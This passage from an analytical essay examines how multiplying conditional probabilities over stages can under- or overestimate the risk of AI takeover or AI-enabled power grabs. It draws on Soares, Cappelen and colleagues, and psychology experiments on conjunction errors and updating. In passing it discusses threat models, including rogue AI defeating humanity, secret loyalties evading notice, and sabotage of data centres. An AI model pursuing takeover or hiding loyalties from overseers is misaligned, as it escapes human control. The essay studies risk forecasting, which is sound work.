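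AronT thinks a second problem is bigger. People usually estimate the chance of something like an AI takeover because somebody else considers it likely. Each stage that comes true is then evidence for the other person's worldview. But knowing that a rival view predicts better than your own doesn't tell you how to reason from it. AronT compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday he should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing. He has learned nothing about Boeing itself, and his reasons for each trade may have been unrelated, but his losses suggest that the market predicts better than he does.

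The hidden-condition calculation also applies when the condition is that the rival is right. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four stages a 10% chance, the rival gives each 90%, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that the rival is right. Under her own view, the outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Weighting the two views by her confidence in each gives 0.67%, which is about 67 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the rival's view. If the first three stages came true, she should be 88% confident that the rival is right.

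To do this sum, she needs only the rival's probability for the whole outcome and her own confidence that the rival is right. She doesn't need to understand the rival's reasoning. She must avoid blending the two views separately at each stage, because that gives 10.8% for each stage and a product of only 0.014%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made a closely related point about scientific risk assessments in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of error. They stressed that this matters mainly for very low estimates, and that the same doubt would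 lower a very high estimate.

How far a forecaster should move towards a rival view also depends on how much the two views disagree about each stage. If both gave stage A an 80% chance, its success would favour neither. If the rival's probabilities were only twice hers at each stage, three successes would raise her confidence in the rival from 1% to 7.5%, not 88%. A rival view may also be right about some stages and wrong about others. A person who correctly predicts that one project will gain a large lead has shown some skill at forecasting AI progress, but perhaps none at forecasting whether soldiers will obey an illegal order. The market in AronT's analogy prices every company by the same process, so its success with three of them is more informative about the fourth.

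AronT's claim about routes is reasonable for the case the post discusses. Most of Carlsmith's premises are close to necessary for the takeover he describes, though AronT makes an exception for the difficulty of aligning AI, since people might also lose control to large networks of individually aligned systems. Omitted routes could still be a serious problem for other lists. In the invented power grab, for example, the large lead is plainly not necessary. Accounting for dependence between stages also cannot raise the estimate above the probability of the least likely stage, but adding routes can.

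A commenter on the post went further, arguing that a tiny number obtained by multiplying six stages has at least a 90% chance of being a severe underestimate. The commenter assigned a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the others, and multiplied these to get 8%. This is itself a staged estimate built from middling guesses. The commenter also overlooked the possibility that a probability set too high at one stage could offset one set too low at another.

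AronT supports the argument with a mathematical result derived from *Logical Induction* (2016). That paper studies how a reasoner with limited computing time could give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and calls the reasoner a "logical inductor" if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

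The result combines two theorems. The first shows that if a fast program prints an endless series of true statements with extremely long proofs, a logical inductor will come to give each new statement a probability close to 1 well before it could check the proof. Otherwise, a trader could profit forever by buying the statements at low prices. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. The second theorem shows that a logical inductor conditioned on further statements is still a logical inductor, as long as those statements are consistent. So if we assume the program's first *n* statements are true, the probability of the next one approaches 1 as *n* grows, however unlikely each statement looked at first and even if none of them logically implies another.

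That resembles trusting a rival who keeps being right, but it gives little guidance about a short list. The result is about what happens eventually, and the paper warns that this may take a very long time. A logical inductor would still qualify as one even if someone replaced its probabilities with nonsense for any finite number of days.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a rival who predicts that every stage will happen has a 1% chance of being right about all of them, however many there are. The product of the forecaster's conditional probabilities then can't be below 1%. Seven stages at 50% would bring it to 0.8%, so she can give at most six stages a probability of 50% or less, which is the number of stages on Silver's list.

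## How can reasoning in stages make the estimate too high?

Yudkowsky complained about staged estimates that come out too low. In a passage that Harms quotes, Bentham's Bulldog answered that people can err in either direction. A forecaster can make an estimate too high by updating too much on a success she has only imagined, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's main charge.

### Updating too much

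To estimate stage D of the invented power grab, a forecaster has to suppose that A, B and C have already happened, which is called conditional-on-success framing. Yudkowsky thinks that people who do this adjust their estimates too little. They could also adjust them too much, because it is natural to picture a company with an enormous lead, leaders who answer to nobody and a plan that is well advanced. The last step then seems almost certain. But the condition also covers less favorable cases, such as a lead that is already shrinking, and the right probability is an average over all of them. In some experiments, people who imagined an event then judged it more likely.

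In the example with the hidden condition, the correct probabilities were 30%, 70%, 87% and 90%, and the chance of all four stages was 16.4%. A forecaster who correctly gives A 30% but gives each later stage 95% will get 0.3 × 0.95³, or 25.7%. Whatever she learns, 95% is too high, because each stage has only a 90% chance even when the hidden condition holds. If she made the smaller mistake of becoming certain of that condition as soon as A happened, she would give each later stage 90% and get 21.9%.

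These answers are too high, but not wildly so. No probability can exceed 100%, so the later stages can never lift the product above the probability of the first. Here that ceiling is 30%. There is no similar floor above zero:

| Probability given to each of B, C and D | Estimate for all four stages | Multiple of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no updating) | 0.81% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 3.75% | 0.23 |
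| 70% | 10.3% | 0.63 |
| 95% | 25.7% | 1.57 |
| 100% | 30% | 1.83 |

Adding stages widens the gap between these estimates. With ten stages of the same kind, the correct answer is 8.7%. A forecaster who never updated would get 0.0006%, and one who updated as far as possible would still get 30%.

The ceiling is only useful if the first stage is unlikely. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6% starts with a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents. Someone who accepted that figure but put each of the other four stages at 95% would get 73%, about 28 times his estimate.

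The estimate is also much too high when the later stages are improbable. Suppose a large lead usually brings unchecked control, but few people in that position would try to seize power and most attempts would fail. The correct probabilities might be 30%, 70%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 0.42%. A forecaster who puts the last three at 95% each still gets 25.7%, which is 61 times too high.

The error can be measured in percentage points as well as a ratio. Updating too little can lower the estimate by at most the correct probability, which was 16.4% in the original example. In the last example, updating too much raises the estimate by 25 percentage points. The difference in points matters when deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected harm is proportional to the probability.

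### Quoting a probability without its condition

Even if a forecaster gets every conditional probability right, people can come away with too high an estimate when they remember only one of them. In the hidden-condition example, a power grab has a 90% chance of succeeding if the first three stages all happen. There is only an 18.3% chance that they do, so the overall risk is 16.4%. Someone who repeats the 90% figure without its condition overstates the risk more than fivefold.

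The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim of this kind. Harms points out that Yudkowsky and Soares call that claim "an easy call" but do not say the same about whether humanity will build superintelligence soon. A reader who is 95% sure that the title is true and sees a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence should put the overall risk from this source at 47.5%. Some experts' forecasts of AI power grabs are conditional on rapid AI progress.

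Some decisions depend on the conditional figure. A government deciding whether to let a company keep an unchecked lead needs to know what would happen if it did. Harms dislikes overall estimates that are low partly because humanity might stop building AI, since they hide how bad he thinks it would be to continue. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, likewise suggest that someone choosing a safety strategy may want the probability of disaster given each strategy, instead of a single figure based on an assumption about which one people will choose.

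Multiplying by the probability of the condition still leaves out cases where the outcome happens without that condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore adds a separate term for permanent outcomes that don't involve the AI catastrophe it specifies, such as a gradual loss of human power.

### When success provokes resistance

The examples so far have mostly had positive dependence, where one success makes the next more likely. But a gain for plotters can also alarm the people able to stop them. Suppose two stages each have an overall probability of 50%. If they are independent, both happen 25% of the time. If success at the first cuts the chance of the second to 20%, both happen only 10% of the time. (The second stage must then have an 80% chance when the first fails, to keep its overall probability at 50%.)

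A large lead in AI would give outsiders an obvious reason to react. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building safeguards into AI chips, warns that if one state seems about to pull far ahead by using AI to speed up AI research, its rivals might take military action to prevent such a concentration of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how rivals might start with spying, then have insiders tamper with a model's training data, then attack the cooling systems or power supply of the leader's data centres, and in dire circumstances turn to wider hostilities. The leader could protect its data centres by burying them, but that would raise the total cost into the hundreds of billions and leave less money for chips.

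In the hidden-condition example, if reactions like these cut the chance of success at stage D from 90% to 30%, the overall probability falls from 16.4% to 5.5%.

Resistance can also come from inside a company. In March 2018, reports revealed Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. The same paper describes protesters having less leverage over Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government, because its terms guarantee continued service and shield it from outside pressure.

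It is uncertain how strong such reactions would be. In their paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give some weight to the idea that an AI accident could lead to a ban on more powerful systems. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and a later system that can get past the safety technology destroys humanity. A failed AI coup might similarly frighten other countries into adopting protections, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed. But when two critics proposed that unrest over automation might lead to a ban, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they knew of no good example of such unrest permanently ending automation in a field. The Luddites failed to end it, and the closest example in the reply was New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

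Success at one stage might also make later stages easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company and entrench themselves. They would then control the more powerful AI that might otherwise have helped to restore the balance. People can resist only what they notice, so the secret loyalties that Forethought describes might provoke no reaction until it was too late. A forecaster therefore has to ask, for each stage, who would notice it happening and what they could still do about it, because assuming that momentum always builds makes the estimate too high and assuming that resistance always builds makes it too low.

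### Splitting safety into many requirements

A worried person can make an event look likely by listing many things that must all go right to prevent it, or many ways it could happen, just as a sceptic can make it look unlikely by listing many things that have to happen first.

Suppose a forecaster lists ten routes to an AI power grab and gives each a 5% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If they all depend on the same thing and always happen together, it is 5%. (It could reach 50%, but only if no two could ever happen together.)

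The reluctance to give extreme probabilities now pushes the estimate up. If the true chance of a power grab is 5% and someone divides it into ten independent routes of equal size, each route should get about 0.5%. A forecaster who won't go below 2% for anything so speculative will give each route 2% and get a total of about 18%. Dividing the same risk into more routes would raise her estimate further. The "other" entries in Kaufman's first cryonics estimate raised his estimated chance of failure in a similar way.

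Time can be split in the same way. Harms imagines someone estimating the risk from superintelligence separately for each of the next hundred years. Knowing nothing about 2093, the person decides that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence that year feels reasonable. Using the same estimate for every year gives a 63% chance of doom within the century. Harms uses this example to warn against estimating each stage by feel.

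The 63% figure is based on treating the years as independent, which they are not if nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk is 10%, and a 90% chance that it is zero. The first-year risk is still 1%, but the risk over the century is just under 10%. Each safe year is evidence that the technology is harmless, so the conditional risk should fall. Cappelen and colleagues rely on accumulating risk when they argue that human oversight of powerful AI is unlikely to last for thousands of years. They note that small risks build up only if they are not perfectly correlated, and they expect each new capability to bring new danger. Whether their argument works depends on how independent these new dangers are of the earlier ones.

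An estimate that combines several routes to disaster can also be too high if it takes each route's probability from a different policy. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted parties might reduce some dangers while making concentration of power worse, and that distributing AI widely might do the opposite. Suppose restriction brings a 20% chance of a power grab and a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack by outsiders, and wide distribution swaps those figures. If the two disasters are independent, the chance of at least one is 21.6% under either policy. Combining the 20% chance of a power grab under restriction with the 20% chance of an attack under distribution gives 36%, which is too high for either policy.

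To avoid double counting, an estimate can include each further route only in cases where the earlier ones have not happened. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for two paths to doom that might follow an AI takeover. If each path has a 50% chance, adding them would make doom certain. Counting the second path only in the half of cases where the first does not happen gives 75%.

### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

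An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several things is enough to bring it about, and conjunctive if it needs all of them. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares complained that people thought he was predicting a long chain of events that all had to happen before AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's) could ruin the world. He thought that ruin was the default and that survival needed a lot to go right. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He left out misuse by humans, so the figure covers AI takeover but not human power grabs.

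His requirements fall into three groups. First, the state of the world must allow somebody to use AGI to make things safe, which probably means either that one organisation is years ahead or that all the leading ones are cautious and friendly. Second, researchers must solve alignment, the technical problem of building AI that reliably does what good people want, and must foresee every lethal difficulty in time. Third, the organisation that builds AGI first must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must not splinter or leak its technology.

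If the three groups were independent, their probabilities would need to average about 46% for survival to reach 10%. Soares anticipated the charge that he was committing the dual of the multiple-stage fallacy, and agreed that the requirements are correlated and that survival is more likely than the product of their probabilities. He thought humanity's general competence linked them, and he judged that competence to be low after watching the US government's response to COVID. He wrote that however many problems were added, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about that competence.

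Some invented numbers show that the estimate then depends mostly on this one judgement and little on the list itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity proves competent. If it does, each group of requirements has a 90% chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Treating the groups as independent gives a 0.6% chance of survival. The correct figure is 7.4%, so ruin is still over 90% likely. But if the chance of competence is 40%, the chance of ruin drops to 71%. Soares's floor is also not quite as firm as he suggests. If there were twenty separate requirements and even a competent humanity had only a 90% chance of meeting each, it would have just a 12% chance of meeting them all.

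A commenter called titotal noticed that the post omitted the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar, and cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human skill at the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also presents this step as disjunctive, since any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, might be enough for AI to quickly outperform humans in science and engineering. Even if that is right, outperforming humans in science is not the same as defeating them. Ruin is disjunctive in Soares's sense only if failing a single requirement is close to fatal even when the others go well. This is a separate claim, and Soares grants that it isn't always true, because a good enough technical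 solution might make up for a badly run team.

A reply to Soares, *ai doom is not only disjunctive*, argues that this framing settles very little, because any event can be written as a list of requirements or of alternatives. Ten requirements that each have a 99% chance of being met still have about a 90% chance of all being met. The post's author thought some of Soares's conditions were nearly certain once the others were in place, and one, having alignment researchers closely involved in building AGI, seemed basically to have happened already.

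The reply then uses both structures. For the first AGI project to cause doom, the AI must have an incentive to take over (35%), its makers must fail to align it (25%), it must get access to the outside world (75%) and it must be powerful enough to succeed (80%). Each figure after the first is conditional on the earlier ones, and the product is 5.25%. But people will build many AGIs, and every one of them has to be safe, so the author's overall estimate is about 25%. If projects were independent and each carried a 5.25% risk, between five and six would bring the total to 25%, and twenty would bring it to 66%. The author expects far more than twenty, but also expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and the risk from each to fall as alignment improves. AI power grabs have the same structure, since each attempt has to pass through several stages but any one of many groups might try.

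### Upper and lower bounds

Splitting survival into parts does not always inflate the estimate of risk. Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity could survive: science hits a barrier, humanity bans dangerous research, powerful AI has harmless goals, or people can detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy them. Any one of these would be enough, whereas Soares's requirements must all hold. The probability of doom is therefore the product of four conditional probabilities of failure. It is 66% if each story has a 10% chance of coming true, 6% if each has a 50% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

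An estimate based on a list like this is too high if the list omits a survival story. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, suggested one in which many powerful AI systems keep each other in check. A fifth story with a 10% chance would lower the 66% to 59%. Dung argued that lists of ways to survive tend to overestimate the risk and lists of ways to be destroyed tend to underestimate it, because people overlook entries in both. He proposed using the first kind of list to set an upper bound on the risk and the second to set a lower bound. If the lower bound were above the upper, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

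Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their estimate was an upper bound, but doubted that it was much too high. They compared making it to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. There could always be another reason, but it would be odd if the real one were not on the list. However, people know from experience why friends miss parties, and they have no such experience of how a species might survive superintelligence.

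Dung's bounds also hold only if the probabilities in each list are accurate. A forecaster who describes a single route to a power grab and puts every later stage at 95% may call the product a lower bound because she has left out the other routes. But if the 95% figures are too high, the product can still exceed the true risk from all routes combined.

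## How do people judge chains of dependent events?

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on many of the habits that supposedly distort staged estimates. One of their oldest findings is that people who judge a chain of events as a whole usually overestimate its probability, which seems to contradict Yudkowsky.

### Judging a whole chain

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles, one depending on a single event and the other on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe three of the bets. A player could win by:

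- drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance);
- drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time (48%);
- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%).

Most people chose the less likely event in both comparisons. They preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and they preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven tries.

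A common explanation is that people anchor on the chance of a single step, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. Anchoring would also explain a seemingly opposite result. In *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems*, Gneezy told people the odds at each stage of a process that tended to drift upwards. Their answers stayed close to the odds for one stage, and they underestimated the chance of long-run success. Someone with a 60% chance of winning each round of a game has an 85% chance of winning most of 25 rounds, so a person anchored on 60% will guess too low.

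People therefore overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that need every step to go right, and underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can still happen if some steps fail. The invented power grab needs all four of its stages, so anchoring should make it look too likely. Anchoring should also make the chance that at least one of many groups succeeds in a power grab look too small.

Practice does not seem to correct the error. In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people with more experience of the separate events became better at telling likely combinations from unlikely ones, but overestimated the combinations as much as before.

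In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested how people judge political events, which, unlike draws of marbles, have no known odds. They tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the pull of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. These estimates are inconsistent, because an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion.

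The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of. The effect was smaller when the added cause was obvious. Forecasters estimated a 0.22% probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

A likely ending can also make a chain of events more believable. In 1980, after Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that he reached the 1981 final. Seventy-two percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. A story about plotters who suffer a setback and then prevail might likewise seem more probable than the setback alone.

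### Judging a chain and multiplying its stages

These people were judging the whole chain in their heads, whereas someone who makes a staged estimate judges each stage and then multiplies. Anyone who multiplies seven 0.9s together will get 48% and turn down the seven-marble bet, whatever her intuition about it. But multiplying doesn't correct the estimates for the individual stages, and those are what Yudkowsky complains about.

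The same person can overestimate a chain of events when judging it as a whole and underestimate it when multiplying its stages. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman review earlier studies in which people generally gave a combination of events a higher probability than the product of their own answers for its parts. In the hidden-condition example, where the correct probability of all four stages was 16.4%, a forecaster might hear the story of the power grab and say 25%, which is the usual overestimate. She might then multiply the stages' probabilities as if they were independent and get 0.81%, which is a multiple-stage fallacy.

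The laboratory finding weakens one possible lesson from Yudkowsky's argument, that we should trust a direct estimate whenever a staged one comes out lower, because the direct estimate may be too high. It does not refute the argument itself. With marbles, we know that the product of the probabilities is the right answer. We have no such check for a power grab, so a gap between the two estimates shows only that at least one is wrong.

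Asking about the parts makes people more consistent. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be larger than the first, but 65% of the students made this error. The share fell to 31% in a group that first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It was 25% when students estimated numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, and 11% with both changes.

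That is a limited point in favour of staged estimates. The changes made it easier to see that one group of men lies inside the other, but gave no information about how common heart attacks are. A forecaster can likewise follow every rule of probability and still be badly wrong about each stage.

### Do people notice dependence?

People respond to dependence between events when a causal link is obvious. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. The second option cannot be more probable than the first, but 58% chose it. In another version, the second option was that Mr F. had had one or more heart attacks and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. The separate probabilities had not changed, but only 29% of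 90 students chose the second option.

The link between age and heart attacks roughly doubled the number of mistakes. A forecaster who reads that a company's lead lets its leaders escape oversight may likewise find the whole story more convincing than its first half, which would make her direct estimate too high. She may still not raise the conditional probability of a later stage by the right amount, especially if the stages share a cause that is missing from the story.

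Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied how people treat hidden connections between pieces of evidence. They asked people to estimate an unknown quantity from several reports that drew on some of the same information. Suppose four independent measurements are 100, 40, 40 and 20, which average 50. A reader sees the first measurement and three reports, each of which averages it with one of the others. The reader's four numbers are 100, 70, 70 and 60, which average 75. That is too high because every number includes the first measurement.

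Enke and Zimmermann measured the mistake on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap (an answer of 50 in this example) and 1 means ignoring it (75). In their main experiment, the median among 47 people was 0.68, equivalent to an answer of 67 in this example. The median was 0.05 for people whose reports did not overlap. Raising the stakes, which lifted average earnings from about €10 to €19, barely reduced the mistake. In a simpler version, the median fell to zero.

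Most participants knew the arithmetic they needed, and drawing their attention to the overlap greatly changed their answers. So people can handle this kind of dependence, but many don't look for it when the problem is moderately complicated.

The experiment does not show that people ignore dependence between stages. Counting the same evidence several times makes a belief swing too far in either direction, whereas treating positively dependent stages as independent always makes the product too low. A forecaster could make both errors, for instance by relying on five experts who had all read the same report and then multiplying their answers for different stages. She would probably also be overconfident. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman point out that people grow more confident when their pieces of evidence agree, even though predictions are less accurate when the evidence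 agrees because it is redundant.

### Do people update less on imagined events?

Yudkowsky guessed that people update less when they imagine a success than when they observe one. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues had already run an experiment on almost exactly this question in *Updating* (2012).

Researchers asked 60 Princeton students about Bill Clinton's results in swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Each student in one group watched the experimenter look up whether Clinton had won a certain state, then estimated the probability that he had the same result in another. Students in a second group only supposed the result in the first state, and a third group heard nothing about that state. The average estimates were 64% for those who learned the result, 53% for those who supposed it and 51% for those told nothing.

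Learning the result moved the average estimate by 13 percentage points. Supposing it moved the average by only two points, too little to distinguish from no change. Clinton had the same result in both states in 60% of the pairs, so people who learned the result gave estimates that were a little high on average, while people who supposed it gave estimates that were too low. Those who supposed the result were also less accurate case by case. On a scoring rule where always answering 50% earns a penalty of 0.25, their penalty was 0.25, compared with 0.18 for those who learned the result.

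This fits Yudkowsky's claim closely, but each group had only 20 people, and the results of the paper's other two experiments are less clear. Students saw the cards in a deck, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square, and then drew one face down. Some learned what was on one half of the card, others supposed it, and all of them gave a probability for the other half. The supposers were less accurate in both experiments. They missed the correct answer by 16 points in one and 21 in the other, while the learners missed by 9 and 13. But in the experiment with the smaller errors, the supposers also gave more extreme answers than the learners, so imagining the evidence had not made them more cautious.

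Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, ran a larger experiment online with 450 people. The computer picked one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held and had to estimate the probability that the computer had picked a particular bag. A third saw the ball before estimating. Another third had to suppose that it was a particular color, such as blue. The rest gave two estimates, one for if the ball was blue and one for if it was orange.

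| What participants did | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 |
| Supposed one colour | 11.2 |
| Answered for both colours | 9.6 |

Even people who saw the ball gave it too little weight, about 0.76 where the correct weight is 1. People who supposed one colour gave it 0.63. Taken alone, a weight of 0.76 would make someone 74% confident when the evidence should make her 80% confident, and a weight of 0.63 would make her 71% confident.

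Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists whether answering for both colours in advance would make people more or less accurate. Only one predicted the actual result, that it would make them less accurate.

Considering both colours removed the harm when the bags were mirror images, with blue favouring one bag exactly as strongly as orange favoured the other, but it did not help when the bags were lopsided. There is no reason to expect such symmetry in a power grab, so estimating the chance of unchecked control both with and without a large lead in AI may not help a forecaster in the same way.

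Economists have found a related problem in how people make decisions. In a survey of such experiments, Niederle and Vespa call it the failure of contingent thinking. In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) had people bid for a company that was equally likely to be worth 20 or 120. If the bid was at least the company's value, the buyer paid the bid and received one and a half times that value. A bid of 120 always succeeds, but it loses 90 if the company is worth 20 and gains only 60 if it is worth 120. The best bid is 20, unless the buyer likes risk.

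Other participants made a single bid that applied to two companies, one worth 20 and one worth 120. They faced the same arithmetic but no uncertainty. Over a series of such problems with different values, 41.5% of these 183 people settled on the best bids, compared with 19.5% of the 188 who faced one company of unknown value. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues attribute about half of the difficulty to uncertainty itself and the rest to having more than one case to consider. They also describe an earlier experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which about 70% of people eventually found the best strategy when they could see which situation they were in, but only about 20% used it when they then had to choose without knowing.

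Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, found that people in auctions and other problems often chose differently when the experimenters focused them on the situations in which their choice mattered. These experiments studied decisions and did not measure how far people update a probability. But they suggest that many people don't work through the possible situations unless something prompts them to, and an instruction to "assume the earlier stages have happened" relies on people doing so.

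Overall, the evidence supports Yudkowsky on the direction of the error, but not on its size. In the hidden-condition example, the correct chance of all four stages succeeding is 16.4%. A forecaster who gave each imagined success a weight of 0.63 would estimate 11.2%, and with a weight of 0.76 she would estimate 13.3%. Errors like these would matter much less than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. But in the Clinton experiment, the supposers moved only about a sixth as far as the learners. If the forecaster moved each later probability only a sixth of the way from 30% to its correct value, she would estimate 1.7%.

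The difference may be because participants in the bag experiment knew the contents and the rules and could have calculated the answer, while the students thinking about Clinton had to decide for themselves what a win in one state implied about another. Forecasting a power grab is more like the Clinton task, so the larger error may be the better guide, though it comes from a much smaller study.

There is also reason to expect some errors in the opposite direction. Aina and colleagues deliberately left out weak evidence because other recent experiments had found that people overreact to it. If one project's lead in AI is only slight evidence about whether soldiers would obey an illegal order, a forecaster might raise her estimate of the chance that they would obey by too much.

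### Picturing success

Imagining an event can also make the event itself seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the other group did. Carroll published the experiment in 1978, along with a similar one about a college football team's season.

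In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler concluded that people generally become more confident in an outcome after explaining or imagining it. Both require treating the outcome as true for a while, which affects how people interpret the evidence and what further evidence they look for. Considering other possible outcomes can reduce the effect.

This looks like the opposite of the Clinton experiment's result, but the researchers measured different probabilities. Carroll measured belief in the event that people had imagined, while Zhao and colleagues measured belief in another event, given the imagined one. Somebody who vividly pictures a company with a large lead in AI might overrate the chance of the lead and still underrate the chance of its consequences.

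The two errors would then partly cancel. The forecaster in an earlier example moved each later stage only halfway to its correct value and got 5.3%. If picturing the lead also made her raise the first stage from 30% to 40%, she would get 7.1%, still well short of 16.4%.

Both effects can influence a forecaster's estimate for the last stage. To judge whether the plotters would succeed, she has to suppose that they have the lead, the control and the will to try. She may give these assumptions too little weight, which lowers her estimate, but she may also picture the seizure of power in order to judge it, which raises her estimate. The experiments described here test the effects separately, so we can't tell from them which would be stronger.

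### Listing the parts

The way a forecaster divides an event also changes how likely it seems. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, and asked how often each would cause the failure. Some saw a tree with several major branches missing. They should have assigned all the missing cases to the branch for "all other problems", but they assigned only a small part. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

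People overlook possibilities that a list leaves out, even when the list has a catch-all category. A forecaster who describes one route to a power grab and adds a line for "other routes" will probably give that line too low a probability. But forecasters can also overestimate such categories, as Kaufman later thought he had with the "other" entries in his first cryonics estimate.

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Koehler generalised the finding into support theory. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and each description has some amount of support, *s*, which reflects the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

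s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting a description into parts reminds people of possibilities they had passed over, and makes the ones they had thought of more prominent. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a death was due to natural causes. Other students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

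Suppose a forecaster gives the success and failure of a power grab a support of 1 each, and so thinks success is 50% likely. If she splits failure into four kinds with a support of 0.5 each, failure's total support rises to 2 and her estimate of the chance of success falls to 1 in 3. If she instead splits only success, into four routes with the same support, her estimate rises to 2 in 3.

This is the mechanism behind Yudkowsky's complaint about Kaufman's "unpacking", and it applies equally to Soares's list of things that must go right for humanity to survive. We can't use it to determine which of the three answers is best. A longer list can make a forecaster exaggerate, but it can also remind her of real dangers or obstacles she should have counted from the start. A longer list also doesn't always raise the total. In later experiments, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming unusual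 examples of a category could make the category seem less likely, perhaps because people then thought about those examples and neglected the typical ones.

### Explanations of the conjunction fallacy

Researchers disagree about why people judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts, and their explanations have different implications for staged estimates. The best-known case is Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option.

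Tversky and Kahneman attribute the conjunction fallacy to representativeness. Linda's description fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, and people judge by that fit instead of by probability. If they are right, a detailed scenario seems likely when it fits what people already believe about ambitious executives or presidents. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages would then help correct this, because it makes the forecaster consider the parts that fit poorly too.

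Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out the possibility that people had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When they changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% of 75 students still rated the combination higher. They also gave similar problems to practising physicians, who in 91% of cases ranked an unlikely symptom below the same symptom combined with a likely one. Of 62 physicians asked how they had understood a single symptom, 60 said they had taken it to mean that the patient might also have others.

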